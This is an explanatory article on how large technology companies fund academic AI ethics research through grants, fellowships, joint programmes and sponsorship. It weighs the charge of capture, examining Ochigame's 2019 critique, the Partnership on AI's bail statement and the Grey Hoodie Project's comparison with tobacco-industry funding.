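# Big Tech funding of academic AI ethics and the charge of capture

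## How company money reaches AI ethics research, and what capture means

The largest technology companies, known as Big Tech, pay universities, scholars and conferences for work on the social and moral effects of artificial intelligence. Studies differ on which companies count as Big Tech, but Google, Facebook (now Meta), Microsoft and Amazon are typical examples. The funding grew quickly after 2016. Critics call this capture, meaning that the companies have drawn the field away from questions and remedies that would hurt their business. The dispute has centered on a 2019 article by Rodrigo Ochigame, a former graduate researcher at the MIT Media Lab; a comparison with the tobacco industry that Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla published in 2020 and 2021; and the 2021 decision by the field's leading conference to suspend Google as a sponsor.

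Academic AI ethics studies how people are affected by software that sorts them, including whether a hiring or credit model treats groups differently, whether a person it rejects can find out why, who is responsible for its mistakes, and whether some systems should exist at all. Part of the field began inside Microsoft, where computer scientists, with Cynthia Dwork as lead author, published the paper that arguably founded the study of "algorithmic fairness" in 2012, as Ochigame recounts in The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019). The first workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) followed in 2014 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. *Taking Stock at FAccT* (Dudy, Simson and Long, 2026) traces the series through other machine learning meetings to 2018, when it became a standalone conference of the Association for Computing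 Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computing. The conference has been called FAccT since 2020, and its scope has widened from fairness in models to include law, policy and philosophy.

### The channels

Grants are the simplest channel. A company invites proposals or picks a recipient, then pays the university for a project. According to Parviainen's *Big Tech’s Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Google paid Oxford University at least £17 million during the 2010s, though most of that went to technical research and only some to AI ethics. Google also gives awards to individual academics, and its list of recipients includes professors at Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon and ETH Zurich who work on AI privacy and security.

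In April 2026 Google.org, Google's charitable arm, announced a further $15 million for think tanks and academic institutions that study AI's effects on work, infrastructure and security. That brought its Digital Futures Fund to more than $35 million since 2023, according to *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI* (Johnson, 2026). Johnson, the head of Google.org, names several think tanks among the recipients, so universities get less than the full sum. Johnson calls the grantees independent and also praises earlier ones for exploring "innovation-friendly guardrails", which suggests to future applicants what kind of work Google.org prefers. In January 2026 Columbia University (2026) reported another Google.org grant, of more than $1 million, to Empire AI, a consortium of 11 institutions. The City University of New York leads the funded work, a study of how to prepare students for jobs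 that involve AI.

IBM funds AI ethics research through a standing laboratory that it founded with the University of Notre Dame in Indiana. The Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026) lists $345,000 in grants to six teams in January 2025, for subjects such as AI companions, chatbots that imitate the dead, and image descriptions for blind users. The 2026 call offered up to $20,000 for four months of research design, after which successful teams could apply for up to $100,000 more. Five of the ten proposals won the first payment. IBM and the university have equal weight on the lab's steering committee, where IBM's members include the chief operating officer of its research division. One earlier project built a tool to measure the business value of AI ethics, the kind of work a sceptic would expect IBM to fund. But one of the 2026 awards went to a study unlikely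 to flatter a company that sells automation, on how firms get workers to put their expertise into software that may then redefine their jobs.

Student fellowships cost less and reach people earlier in their careers. In *2025-2026 Notre Dame–IBM Technology Ethics Lab Fellows announced*, Walton introduced doctoral students whom the same lab had chosen from more than 20 candidates for a year that ends with twelve fully funded weeks of applied work. Companies also sponsor whole doctorates. A student who has not yet settled on a research topic is probably easier to steer than a tenured professor, though the lab's figures don't measure this.

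Other academics take a company salary alongside a university post, which Birhane, Angius and colleagues point out in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* lets them draw industry pay while publishing under a university's name. The amounts rarely become public. Dwork, for example, became a professor of computer science at Harvard in 2016 while holding a position at Microsoft. Ochigame interviewed her in 2017 about how she came to work on fairness. He reports her saying that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, and that Microsoft managers encouraged her to pursue the subject because the firm was building a new advertising system and wanted to offer a service "free of regulatory problems". He adds that he believes her own intentions were honest.

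Jointly funded programmes and centres involve larger sums. In 2019 Amazon and the US National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds university research, opened a programme on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute about $10 million over three years, according to Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021), so the $20 million usually quoted is twice Amazon's share. Individual awards ran from $750,000 to $1.25 million. NSF (2022) announced the last of three rounds, worth up to $9.5 million.

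Amazon had no part in choosing the winners, as NSF (2019) stated in the call for proposals. This was a real safeguard, but it applied only after the call had been written, and the call asked for research that would help produce AI systems that would be "readily accepted and deployed". Every project had to show computational innovation and have a lead researcher with expertise in computer science. Proofs that some kinds of fairness are mathematically incompatible were welcome, but a legal scholar who wanted to argue against deploying a system at all would have struggled to lead a project. It is unclear how much of this was Amazon's doing, since the NSF's computing directorate, which ran the programme with its social science counterpart, funds computing research anyway.

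Facebook's centre in Munich drew more suspicion. In January 2019 the company promised the Technical University of Munich (TUM) $7.5 million over five years for an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence. In *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, Quiñonero Candela (2019) wrote for Facebook that the company would "offer an industry perspective on academic research proposals" and might share tools and expertise. The institute described the gift, €6.5 million in its figures, as free of conditions or expectations. In Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019), the institute's director, Christoph Lütge, said he had it in writing that the institute could spend the money on any research it liked, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He also said the money would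 pay for temporary doctoral and postdoctoral researchers instead of permanent chairs, so the institute would be under less pressure to win a renewal and less afraid of annoying the company.

That last argument is reasonable, but it depends on the money arriving for the full five years. A published gift letter let Facebook stop paying after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason, according to Knowledge (XXG)'s *TUM School of Social Sciences and Technology*. This is a weak source, a mirror of an old Wikipedia text that relies on German press reports. If it is right, Facebook could leave the institute free to study anything and still be able to withhold most of its budget.

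Conference sponsorship is cheap by comparison. Parviainen notes that in 2023 a company could pay $75,000 to have its logo displayed at FAccT and be thanked by the organisers in their opening and closing remarks.

The last channel is access to company data and computers, which scholars often need to study how a social network ranks posts or how a commercial model behaves at scale. In 2018, after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over misuse of its users' data, Facebook partnered with Social Science One, an academic body based at Harvard, to open some of its data to outside researchers. OpenAI's NextGenAI consortium, launched in 2025, offers 15 founding academic partners, among them Harvard, Oxford and MIT, $50 million in research grants, computing funds and use of its models, as OODA Loop's *OpenAI launches $50M grant program to help fund academic research* reported. The consortium covers AI-assisted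 research of all kinds, and ethics is at most a small part of it. Access matters to the capture debate because a university can replace a lost grant with money from elsewhere, but it can't get Facebook's data from anyone else.

The case for taking company money is straightforward. Public funds are scarce. Phan, Goldenfein and colleagues (2022), critics of such funding, put the average success rate for Australia's most prestigious early-career grant at 17 per cent in *Economies of Virtue*. Companies also have the live systems that research must engage with to stay relevant, as NSF (2021) argued. When scholars frame their questions around such systems, firms can put the answers into products "rapidly and efficiently", according to NSF's *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*.

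### What capture means

Capture is influence strong enough that research or rules serve the companies under study rather than the public, whether or not anyone intends it. Birhane and colleagues distinguish academic capture, which affects the production of knowledge through funding, sponsorship and partnerships, from regulatory capture, which affects the agencies and laws that should restrain an industry. Their wording for academic capture is looser than the definition above, which requires a harmful result. Their wording seems to cover any industry influence on research, even a sponsor pointing a scholar to a better dataset, which may benefit the public. They state that they do not try to measure how much capture occurs.

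A conflict of interest is weaker than capture. It is a financial or other tie that could bias a researcher's judgement, whether or not it does. Everyone on a company grant who studies that company has one, including those who go on to write harsh papers about it. Universities and journals can manage the conflict by disclosure, which means making the tie public, or by sequestration, which means ending it or sharply limiting it. Disclosure can be partial, as it was in Munich. Facebook's $7.5 million was public knowledge, but the science ministry said in a reply published by the Bavarian Landtag, the state parliament, that it did not have the exact text of the contract. In the same reply, the ministry ruled out any influence by Facebook, relying at least partly on what the university had told it. Amazon's exclusion from choosing grant winners at the NSF falls somewhere between disclosure and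 sequestration, because the tie stays in place but the company loses one way of using it.

Ethics washing is a company's use of ethics talk to improve its image or avoid regulation without changing its conduct. In Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019), Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, accused technology firms of building an "industry" of it. Lütge, in defending the Munich institute, conceded that companies sometimes fund academics to help them avoid regulation, but saw nothing wrong with Facebook gaining a better reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer or safer. Capture and ethics washing need not occur together. A company could improve its image with entirely independent research, and might even prefer to, since independent scholars are more credible.

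Much of the argument over capture treats three claims as one, though they need different evidence. Birhane and colleagues write that industry funding "deliberately shapes scientific conclusions to favour industry". Here, "funding" is a claim of exposure (researchers received company money), "shapes" is a claim of influence (the money changed their work), and "deliberately" is a claim of intent (the company meant it to).

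A study can measure academics' exposure to company money from CVs, funding statements and university contracts, but it will undercount where those records are incomplete. The main difficulty is deciding what to include. A current salary and a summer internship ten years ago are both company money, and a study that counts them together will report a high figure that is hard to interpret.

To show that company money influenced researchers, someone has to establish what they would have done without it. One could compare funded scholars with similar unfunded ones, or follow the same people before and after a grant. Either way, a company may choose people who already agree with it. Funded scholars would then look friendlier to industry even though the money had changed nobody's mind. The funding might still affect the field as a whole, because if scholars who favour technical fixes get students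 and staff while those who favour bans do not, the balance of published work shifts.

Evidence of intent has to come from the company's side. Internal memos or testimony from people involved in the funding decisions would be strong evidence, and a pattern of ending funding for recipients after they published criticism would be suggestive. A grant's benefit to the company is very weak evidence of intent, because companies benefit from many things they did not plan.

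Funding can influence research without any instruction from the funder, as in this invented case. A professor studies face recognition, and a grant from a cloud company, due for renewal in June, pays two of her doctoral students. She has drafted two proposals. One would measure how error rates differ by skin colour and suggest better training data. The other would examine whether police forces should buy the technology at all, and she expects the company, which sells it to them, to dislike it. She submits the first and sets the second aside. Nobody at the company has asked her for anything or knows about the second draft. She declares the grant in every paper, and her published work is sound.

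A reader who checked the professor's papers for bias would find none, because the harm is a study she never wrote. The reader can learn from her disclosure who funded her, but not what she left out. Ending the grant would remove the motive, but the grant also pays two students' salaries. She may not be certain herself why she dropped the idea, since the second proposal was also harder to publish. Comparing many professors like her with colleagues who have no sponsor might reveal a pattern, but an outsider would learn of her proposal only if she told someone.

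## 2019: Rodrigo Ochigame's charge that ethical AI served corporate lobbying

Rodrigo Ochigame, a doctoral student at MIT, worked for 14 months in the AI ethics group of Joichi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. Ochigame left the group on 15 August 2019, immediately after Ito published an apology for his ties to Jeffrey Epstein, a financier charged with sex trafficking. Ito had taken Epstein's money for both the lab and his own venture funds. Ochigame's article in The Intercept that December began with the scandal but was mostly about other donors and companies. Ochigame claimed that talk of "ethical AI", which Ito had done much to spread, was "aligned strategically" with a Silicon Valley effort to avoid legally enforceable limits on controversial technologies.

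### The argument

Ochigame describes three ways a government can treat a technology. It can pass no law and leave companies to follow voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that don't much reduce profits, or heavily restrict or ban the technology. Companies tend to accept the first two and oppose bans. Ochigame argues that most well-funded research on "ethical AI" also supports the first two, and so lends academic authority to the companies' position.

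Facial recognition is the main example. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley in California, and Somerville in Massachusetts, passed strict bans. Microsoft meanwhile lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for milder laws that would require tests for bias. Such a law lets Microsoft keep selling the technology. It may even suit a large firm better than no law, since large firms can more easily pay for compliance teams.

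Research on fair algorithms can give legislators choosing between a ban and a bias test a reason to think the test is enough, because it turns bias into something engineers can measure and reduce. By the end of 2018, Facebook and IBM had both announced tools that search for bias. Ochigame says that corporate initiatives like these often cited academic work that Ito had supported, at least in part, through a joint MIT-Harvard fund.

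Ochigame's charge does not require researchers to be dishonest. Ochigame considers Cynthia Dwork sincere, for example. Her account of being encouraged by Microsoft managers is the closest the article comes to evidence of a company's intent in backing research. But it is one scholar's recollection, and wanting an advertising system "free of regulatory problems" could simply mean wanting one that obeys discrimination law.

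### The statement on bail

Ochigame's most detailed evidence concerns the Partnership on AI (PAI), which Amazon, Facebook, Google/DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Universities and non-profits could join, and the Media Lab did. In November 2018 PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a statement for the Judicial Council of California on S.B. 10, a state law that would replace cash bail with a system built on risk assessment tools. These tools use records such as past arrests and convictions to score how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The staff wrote that they saw "room to impact this legislation".

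The lab's researchers had concluded that courts should not use the tools at all. They gave their reasons the following June in a public statement, *Technical Flaws of Pretrial Risk Assessments Raise Grave Concerns* (2019). Arrest records show what the police did, and the police arrest Black and Latino people more often than white people for the same conduct. Violence before trial is also too rare to predict well. In the data behind one well-known tool, 92 per cent of the people flagged as likely to be violent were not arrested for a violent crime. The signatories wrote that such problems "cannot be resolved" by technical means.

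PAI's draft instead listed minimum requirements for using the tools responsibly. One of Ochigame's colleagues warned Ito by email that the draft seemed to "validate" risk assessment by treating it as a technical problem that better data could solve. Another wrote that MIT and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) were giving PAI legitimacy but had no power in it. Ochigame urged Ito to leave PAI, say so publicly and form a rival alliance.

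Ito agreed with much of the criticism, at least in private, but the Media Lab stayed in PAI. He wrote of PAI to David Siegel, a billionaire hedge fund co-chair he also described as a "potential funder": "They water down stuff we try to say". In January 2019 Ochigame and colleagues joined a meeting between Ito and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and PAI's founding co-chair. By Ochigame's account, the two men discussed how the promotion of AI ethics had become "whitewashing", though both said they had started with better intentions.

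According to Ochigame, PAI's staff responded to the objections by adding a statement to the final text that many experts thought no one could justly be detained on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. Ochigame calls this a "meek concession" and says it was easy to make because none of the big companies in PAI sold risk assessment tools for bail.

The published text is tougher than that description suggests. The sentence Ochigame quotes appears almost word for word in Partnership on AI's April 2019 press release, *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice*. In it, PAI advises policymakers to "either avoid using risk assessments altogether for decisions to incarcerate" or find ways to meet ten requirements that it says are largely unmet. Ochigame's article omits this advice. PAI may have sent California an earlier and weaker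 text, but the words Ochigame quotes as the final version match the 2019 release.

The Partnership on AI's accompanying *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* goes further. One option it lists is for courts to stop using the tools to detain people until someone shows that the problems have been overcome, and it states that no existing tool would meet proper standards on every point. It also reports many members' worry that officials would set standards that were easy to meet.

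Ochigame's colleagues still disagreed with PAI. They wanted the tools gone, while PAI left open the possibility of repairing them because its members could not agree on whether repair was possible. Supporters of risk assessment could accept PAI's position. Within days, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures, which describes itself as a leader in putting such tools into use, welcomed the report and endorsed its principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI’s Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019). This lends some support to the fear that a list of requirements would make the tools look respectable. However, an analyst at Upturn, a group critical of the tools, said in PAI's press release that no US jurisdiction he knew of came close to meeting those requirements.

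PAI's effect on S.B. 10 was probably small. HuffPost reported that the bail bond industry campaigned against the law, which never took effect. A referendum had already put the law on hold when PAI's report came out. In November 2020, 56 per cent of California's voters rejected it, according to EPIC's *California Voters Reject Proposition to Mandate Pretrial Risk Assessment Use* (2020). Human Rights Watch and the ACLU of Southern California had also opposed the law because they expected the risk assessment tools to reproduce racial bias.

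### Access Now leaves

Bail was an easier subject for PAI's corporate members than facial recognition, if Ochigame is right that they had nothing to sell for use in bail decisions. All five founding companies worked in the facial recognition market. PAI published an educational resource on facial recognition in 2020 but took no position on whether anyone should use it.

That October the digital rights group Access Now resigned after about a year as a member. It said in its letter that civil society's role in PAI was shrinking, and that it had not found that PAI "influenced or changed the attitude of member companies". Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, and it had concluded that PAI's output could never be made consistent with that position.

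PAI's executive director, Terah Lyons, replied in VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). She said that changing industry practice took time, that PAI's programmes had only been running for two years, and that some companies had already made incremental changes. She cited Facebook's and Microsoft's part in a contest to detect deepfakes, a small concession from either company. She said PAI's fairness work had also influenced companies, but declined to name those involved. On facial recognition, she said PAI decided case by case where it could have the most effect.

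PAI's record up to 2020 therefore fits Ochigame's prediction. It criticised a technology its main corporate backers did not sell and kept quiet about one they did. There are other explanations. Alice Xiang, a researcher at PAI, told VentureBeat in 2019 that PAI chose criminal justice because decisions there affect people's liberty. PAI also looks for consensus, and it could hardly have taken a side on facial recognition when its members included both the ACLU, which backed bans, and Amazon, which sold the technology. But such a deadlock benefits the seller, because the product stays on the market while members argue, and no company has to tell PAI's staff to say nothing.

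### Whose money was it?

The emails about PAI are good evidence that an industry-founded group weakened the advice academics gave it, but much weaker evidence that company money changed academic research. The lab's researchers published their findings six months later without softening them. One email includes a suggestion to redirect "the money we currently allocate in supporting PAI", so at least some of the money was going from the lab to PAI.

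Ochigame's broader claim rests more on the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund, which the Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society anchored. Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017) lists the donors behind the fund's first $27 million. LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and the Omidyar Network, the investment firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, committed $10 million each. The Knight Foundation gave $5 million, and the Hewlett Foundation and the investor Jim Pallotta gave $1 million each.

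None of that money was a grant from a Big Tech company, though nearly three quarters of it came from technology fortunes. The fund also had ties to Microsoft, where Hoffman sat on the board, and to Google, where the fund's first director had led public policy work on AI. Omidyar fits the theory less well because, as the article discloses, he also funded The Intercept, the outlet that attacked the fund.

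Ochigame's own emails make it harder to blame corporate funding for the lab's continued membership in PAI. In December 2018 Ochigame told Ito that the lab could afford to quit precisely because its "tens of millions of dollars" came from foundations and individuals, but Ito stayed. Ochigame argues that the alliances were too convenient, and that Ito raised moral concerns with rich executives in a friendly way while asking them for money. This explanation is plausible, though it is one former employee's interpretation of a boss's behavior. It describes influence through the hope of future funding, which a list of past grants would not reveal.

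The fund's spending does not look like an industry programme either. Of its first $7.6 million in grants, $5.9 million went to the two anchor institutions and the rest to seven other groups, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. Access Now, one of the seven, quit PAI three years later. The fund also paid for the work in *Interventions over Predictions* (Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues, 2017). The paper argued that courts should not use machine learning to predict who will commit crimes, and that it should instead be used to study what drives crime and how to reduce it. Ito was a co-author, as was Jonathan Zittrain, a co-founder of the Berkman Klein Center.

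Both men also signed the June 2019 statement against risk assessment, as did Ochigame. The Berkman Klein Center counted 27 signatories and noted that they had sent the statement to California, among other places. In Ochigame's terms, Ito, whom the article presents as central to the corporate alliance, was publicly calling for a technology to be abandoned. But if PAI risked little by criticising bail algorithms because its companies didn't sell them, as Ochigame argued, then Ito risked little too.

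Fairness research predates the fund and the companies' 2018 announcements. Ochigame acknowledges "a handful of papers" from earlier years, including the 2012 Microsoft paper, and Partnership on AI staff cite work on discrimination in data mining from 2008. PAI's report also offers a different reason for the field's later growth. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published data on COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, and the report says much of the technical literature on fairness over the following years came from that one dataset. By April 2019 it had at least 154 academic citations. PAI has an interest in this explanation, but it is a good one. A public table of scores and outcomes makes it easy for researchers to write papers comparing error rates, so it might have pushed the field towards technical fixes even without a sponsor.

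### Two possible counterexamples

Research on facial recognition is a better test than research on bail, because the companies had facial recognition sales to lose. *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini of the Media Lab and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published in 2018, tested commercial systems from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The systems made almost no errors on lighter-skinned men, but the worst of them misclassified darker-skinned women about a third of the time. The study embarrassed Gebru's own employer, and it came from a lab funded largely by corporate memberships.

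*Gender Shades* shows that a corporate-funded lab could produce work that hurt companies, but it only partly answers Ochigame's charge. Companies can fix unequal error rates with better training data, and Microsoft and IBM did improve their systems afterwards. A firm that wanted bias tests instead of a ban could cite the study in support, while campaigners could cite it as a reason to stop police from using the technology.

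AI Now, a research institute at New York University, is the stronger counterexample. A Microsoft researcher co-founded it, and Microsoft, Google and DeepMind paid part of its costs, as Ochigame notes. Yet in its 2019 annual report, published the same month as Ochigame's article, AI Now called for a ban on using software that supposedly reads emotions to make important decisions about people's lives, and for a halt to facial recognition in sensitive settings until lawmakers regulated it. It had also joined the critics of S.B. 10 who wrote Upturn's *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information*. It is unclear how much company money AI Now was still taking by then, but early company money did not stop it from asking for bans.

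A few such cases don't refute Ochigame's claim, which is about "the majority of well-funded work". But the article doesn't count the remedies that funded papers support or compare funded papers with unfunded ones.

### Replies

Ito and Suleyman did not respond to The Intercept's requests for comment, and Microsoft declined to comment. Neither PAI nor the Berkman Klein Center appears to have published a reply to the article, though PAI had a decent answer in its own report.

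Some other scholars thought Ochigame had oversimplified the story and ignored many of the people behind tech ethics, according to *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022), a collection of critical papers on the field. Lilly Irani, a critic of the technology industry, objected that "AI ethics is not a movement". Ruha Benjamin, a Princeton sociologist who had signed the June statement on bail, said that many scholars "do not frame our work as 'ethical AI'". This dispute is partly about labels, but it matters to Ochigame's claim. If scholars who favour bans avoid the term, a survey of "ethical AI" will find mostly work that companies approve of, regardless of who paid for it.

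Elettra Bietti, a legal scholar, objected to this style of criticism on philosophical grounds before Ochigame's article appeared. Her paper, *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (Bietti, 2020), is dated 1 December 2019. She accepts that companies use ethics talk as cover for weak regulation, but complains that critics have started to treat ethics itself as the cover. They reduce it to ethics boards and principles, or set it against political organising, and dismiss moral philosophy as ivory-tower work. Bietti sees moral philosophy as a way of inquiring into which policies are better, including whether self-regulation is acceptable at all.

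Ochigame is only partly open to this objection. Ochigame calls some AI ethics research "useful and nuanced", especially in the humanities and social sciences, and concludes with a moral claim, that no defensible ethics can avoid the need for legal restrictions on mass surveillance. The weakness Bietti identifies is in how Ochigame sorts research. Putting a paper on the companies' side because it recommends technical adjustments does not show whether the recommendation is right. For some technologies, a mandatory bias test may be the best policy even if Microsoft lobbied for it.

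Van Maanen (2022), in *AI Ethics, Ethics Washing, and the Need to Politicize Data Ethics*, puts more of the blame on how academics usually practise ethics, with a focus on principles, dilemmas and theory. If he is right, a university could refuse all corporate funding and still produce ethics that companies find easy to accept.

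## 2020 and 2021: the Grey Hoodie Project's comparison with Big Tobacco

Ochigame's article was about one laboratory and its allies. Mohamed Abdalla, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Toronto, and his brother Moustafa, a student at Harvard Medical School, tried to count how many AI ethics researchers had taken company money. They also compared technology companies' activities in universities with those of tobacco companies. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) came out as a preprint in September 2020, and a revised version (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) appeared the following May at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society. The title replaces the lab coat of Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco campaign to recruit scientists, with a programmer's hoodie. Williams (2021) reported in *The paper has been very divisive* that Mohamed Abdalla's disillusionment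 with Google began when he was an intern there in 2017.

### What the tobacco companies did

In 1952 Reader's Digest, then a leading source of medical information for the American public, ran an article on research linking smoking to lung cancer, and demand for cigarettes fell. Tobacco companies privately accepted the research, but in 1954, with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. In it they called people's health "a basic responsibility, paramount to every other consideration".

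The tobacco companies also founded a committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to pay independent scientists to study smoking and health. By 1986 the council had provided more than $130 million in support, and the research had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Distinguished scientists advised it, and Abdalla and Abdalla don't doubt that much of the research was good. But internal documents released through litigation in the 1990s showed that lawyers, more often than scientists, decided who got the money. The lawyers refused proposals that accepted that nicotine was addictive or smoking dangerous, and looked for projects that might link lung cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds.

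### Four aims

The brothers take from this history four aims that research funding served, and look for each of them in the technology industry.

One goal was to improve the industry's public image. At a product liability trial in Mississippi in 1990, tobacco lawyers showed jurors a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported. The technology example comes from Mark Zuckerberg's testimony to the US Congress after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, promised that independent academics would study the abuse of social media in elections. The lawyers and Facebook were both using academics to vouch for their industries. Zuckerberg also said that Facebook would have no prior control over what the academics published, which was a useful safeguard if the company kept to it.

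As an example of tobacco companies' influence over universities, the Grey Hoodie Project cites Imperial Tobacco, which stopped funding an annual conference at Toronto's law faculty after students there helped to bring criminal charges against a pharmacy chain for selling tobacco to a minor. The Abdalla brothers give no example this direct for technology. They point to Toronto's Vector Institute, an AI research centre that gets about a third of its money from industry and has stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders cause, but they concede that the money may not be the reason. Vector also funded Mohamed Abdalla, so its industry money did not stop it from supporting a critic.

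"The Grey Hoodie Project" has better evidence on conferences. All but one of the workshops on ethics or fairness at NeurIPS from 2015 to 2019 had at least one organiser with a current or recent Big Tech affiliation. The exception was a workshop on AI in finance, which featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

The tobacco council influenced research questions by steering money away from the effects of smoking and towards the basic science of cancer. The Abdallas' main example from the technology industry is Google's instruction to its own scientists to "strike a positive tone" in their papers, which shows control over employees. They suggest that grants to universities may go through similar public relations checks, but they have no rejected proposal or internal memo as evidence.

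The last aim was to find receptive academics. Through Whitecoat, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no earlier tobacco ties who might testify against limits on second-hand smoke. The paper's evidence about technology companies is strongest on this aim, because some of it comes from inside a company. Google had denied that policy influence drove its work with universities "in any way". A former employee of its policy and public relations department publicly contradicted this, describing a case of having deliberately used a professor to influence policy. This is testimony about intent, but it covers only one case, which may not have concerned AI ethics. The brothers also cite journalism about academics who got industry money after publishing views the companies liked, so the money rewarded positions they already held.

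The comparison with tobacco may also prove less than it seems to. In a 2020 podcast interview from the Future of Life Institute, *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity*, Abdalla agreed that oil companies use the same tactics, and called them "simply industry's reaction to any sort of possible legislation". If most threatened industries fund academics for these reasons, tobacco stands out because its companies knew that smoking caused cancer and paid to obscure it, and the paper describes nothing equivalent for AI.

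### Counting the professors

The brothers listed all 267 tenure-track research professors in the computer science departments of MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto, and searched their public CVs and websites for funding from 14 companies. The companies were Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Nvidia, IBM, Samsung, Huawei, Alibaba, Uber, OpenAI and Element AI. Professors counted as ethics faculty if they had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. The table gives the counts for grants and awards that went directly to a professor. The last column shows how low or high the true share could be, depending on the unknown cases.

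| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known cases | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29–73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36–74% |
| At least one ethics paper | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39–71% |

The best-known result is that 19 of 33 ethics faculty, or 58 per cent, had received Big Tech funding. The brothers could not determine the funding of another 16, so the true share lies between 39 and 71 per cent. That range assumes the CVs were complete, because the brothers counted professors whose CVs listed no company grant as having had none.

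The share was also 58 per cent among AI faculty in general, so ethics researchers were not unusual. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that it is higher for ethics faculty than for all computer scientists, but the gap depends on very few people. Exactly half of the other professors with known funding had company money. The gap would have disappeared if three of the 19 funded ethics professors had had no company money.

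When the brothers added past jobs, internships and student funding, 32 of 33 ethics faculty (97 per cent) had some tie, against 88 per cent of AI faculty. This figure is less reliable than the one for direct funding, because a single internship on a CV is enough for a "yes", while a "no" requires a full record. The direct funding count put two MIT ethics professors under "no". The wider count has nobody at MIT under "no" and two more people under "unknown", so these two seem to have dropped out of the percentage. The 32 with a known tie are 65 per cent of all 49 ethics faculty.

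Both counts cover whole careers and don't measure how much funding people received. They also leave out the philosophers, lawyers and sociologists who work on AI ethics outside computer science departments, and who probably have fewer company ties.

The brothers also did a smaller count of commentaries on AI's social effects in Nature and Science. Of the 17 published after 2015, ten (59 per cent) had at least one author with a financial tie to one of the companies at some time. A piece with six authors has six chances to be counted, so this method would give a high figure even if ties were fairly uncommon among individuals.

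All of this measures exposure to Big Tech funding. The Abdallas nevertheless write that 58 per cent of AI ethics faculty "are looking to Big Tech for money", and that the companies can therefore influence what they work on. The data show that 19 people had received money at some point, but not that any of them was seeking more or had changed a project to get it.

Other writers dropped more of the qualifiers. The Register's *Big Tech bankrolling AI ethics research and events seems very familiar* (2021) gave the 58 per cent figure without mentioning the unknown cases. VentureBeat's *What Big Tech and Big Tobacco research funding have in common* reported "nearly 60%" for faculty in general, but the paper's figure is 52 per cent. Slashdot's *Many Top AI Researchers Get Financial Backing From Big Tech* opened by giving the figure as 58 per cent of faculty at the four universities, though the text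 below gave the correct count of 48 out of 83. USC's *Ethics Behind Industry-Funded Research* merged the two counts into 33 ethics professors who published in Nature and Science.

### Limits, objections and remedies

The brothers became more careful between versions. In 2020 they wrote that Big Tech "is actively distorting" academia, and in 2021 that it "can actively distort" it. They added that they do not claim the companies are trying to influence academia, because they cannot prove it. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but none has done the same for technology companies. They claim instead that industry money warps research whatever anyone intends. They don't always keep to this, since in the revised paper they still explain the title as a reference to "the buying out of technical academics".

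The Grey Hoodie Project openly acknowledges that it chose tobacco partly for its emotional force. Early readers had been defensive and could not see how funding might sway research, but they engaged more critically once the comparison had set off a "negative gut reaction". That may be good teaching, but the reaction comes from the tobacco industry's lies and the deaths from smoking, and the paper does not show equivalents in AI. It concedes that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and that a death from smoking is much easier to point to than damage to democracy from Facebook's recommendation algorithm.

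Some of those early readers thought peer review was enough protection. The Abdallas answer that medicine and public health also had peer review, and did not regard it as a solution to the influence of tobacco money. They are right as far as the choice of topics is concerned, because reviewers can catch a bad method but only see the studies that someone has decided to do.

Mohamed Abdalla told The Register that all of FAccT's reviewers gave the paper the lowest possible score, while two of the three at AIES gave it the highest. FAccT had Big Tech sponsors, but its reviewers could also have objected to the paper inferring influence from exposure to industry funding. Google replied to The Register that it had made more than 6,500 research grants in 15 years, and that several of its programmes give "unrestricted funding". Researchers who receive such money are free to choose their topics, though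 they may still hope for another grant. Google had also once questioned critical research because a rival, Oracle, funded the group behind it, and the brothers note that this is the same argument they make.

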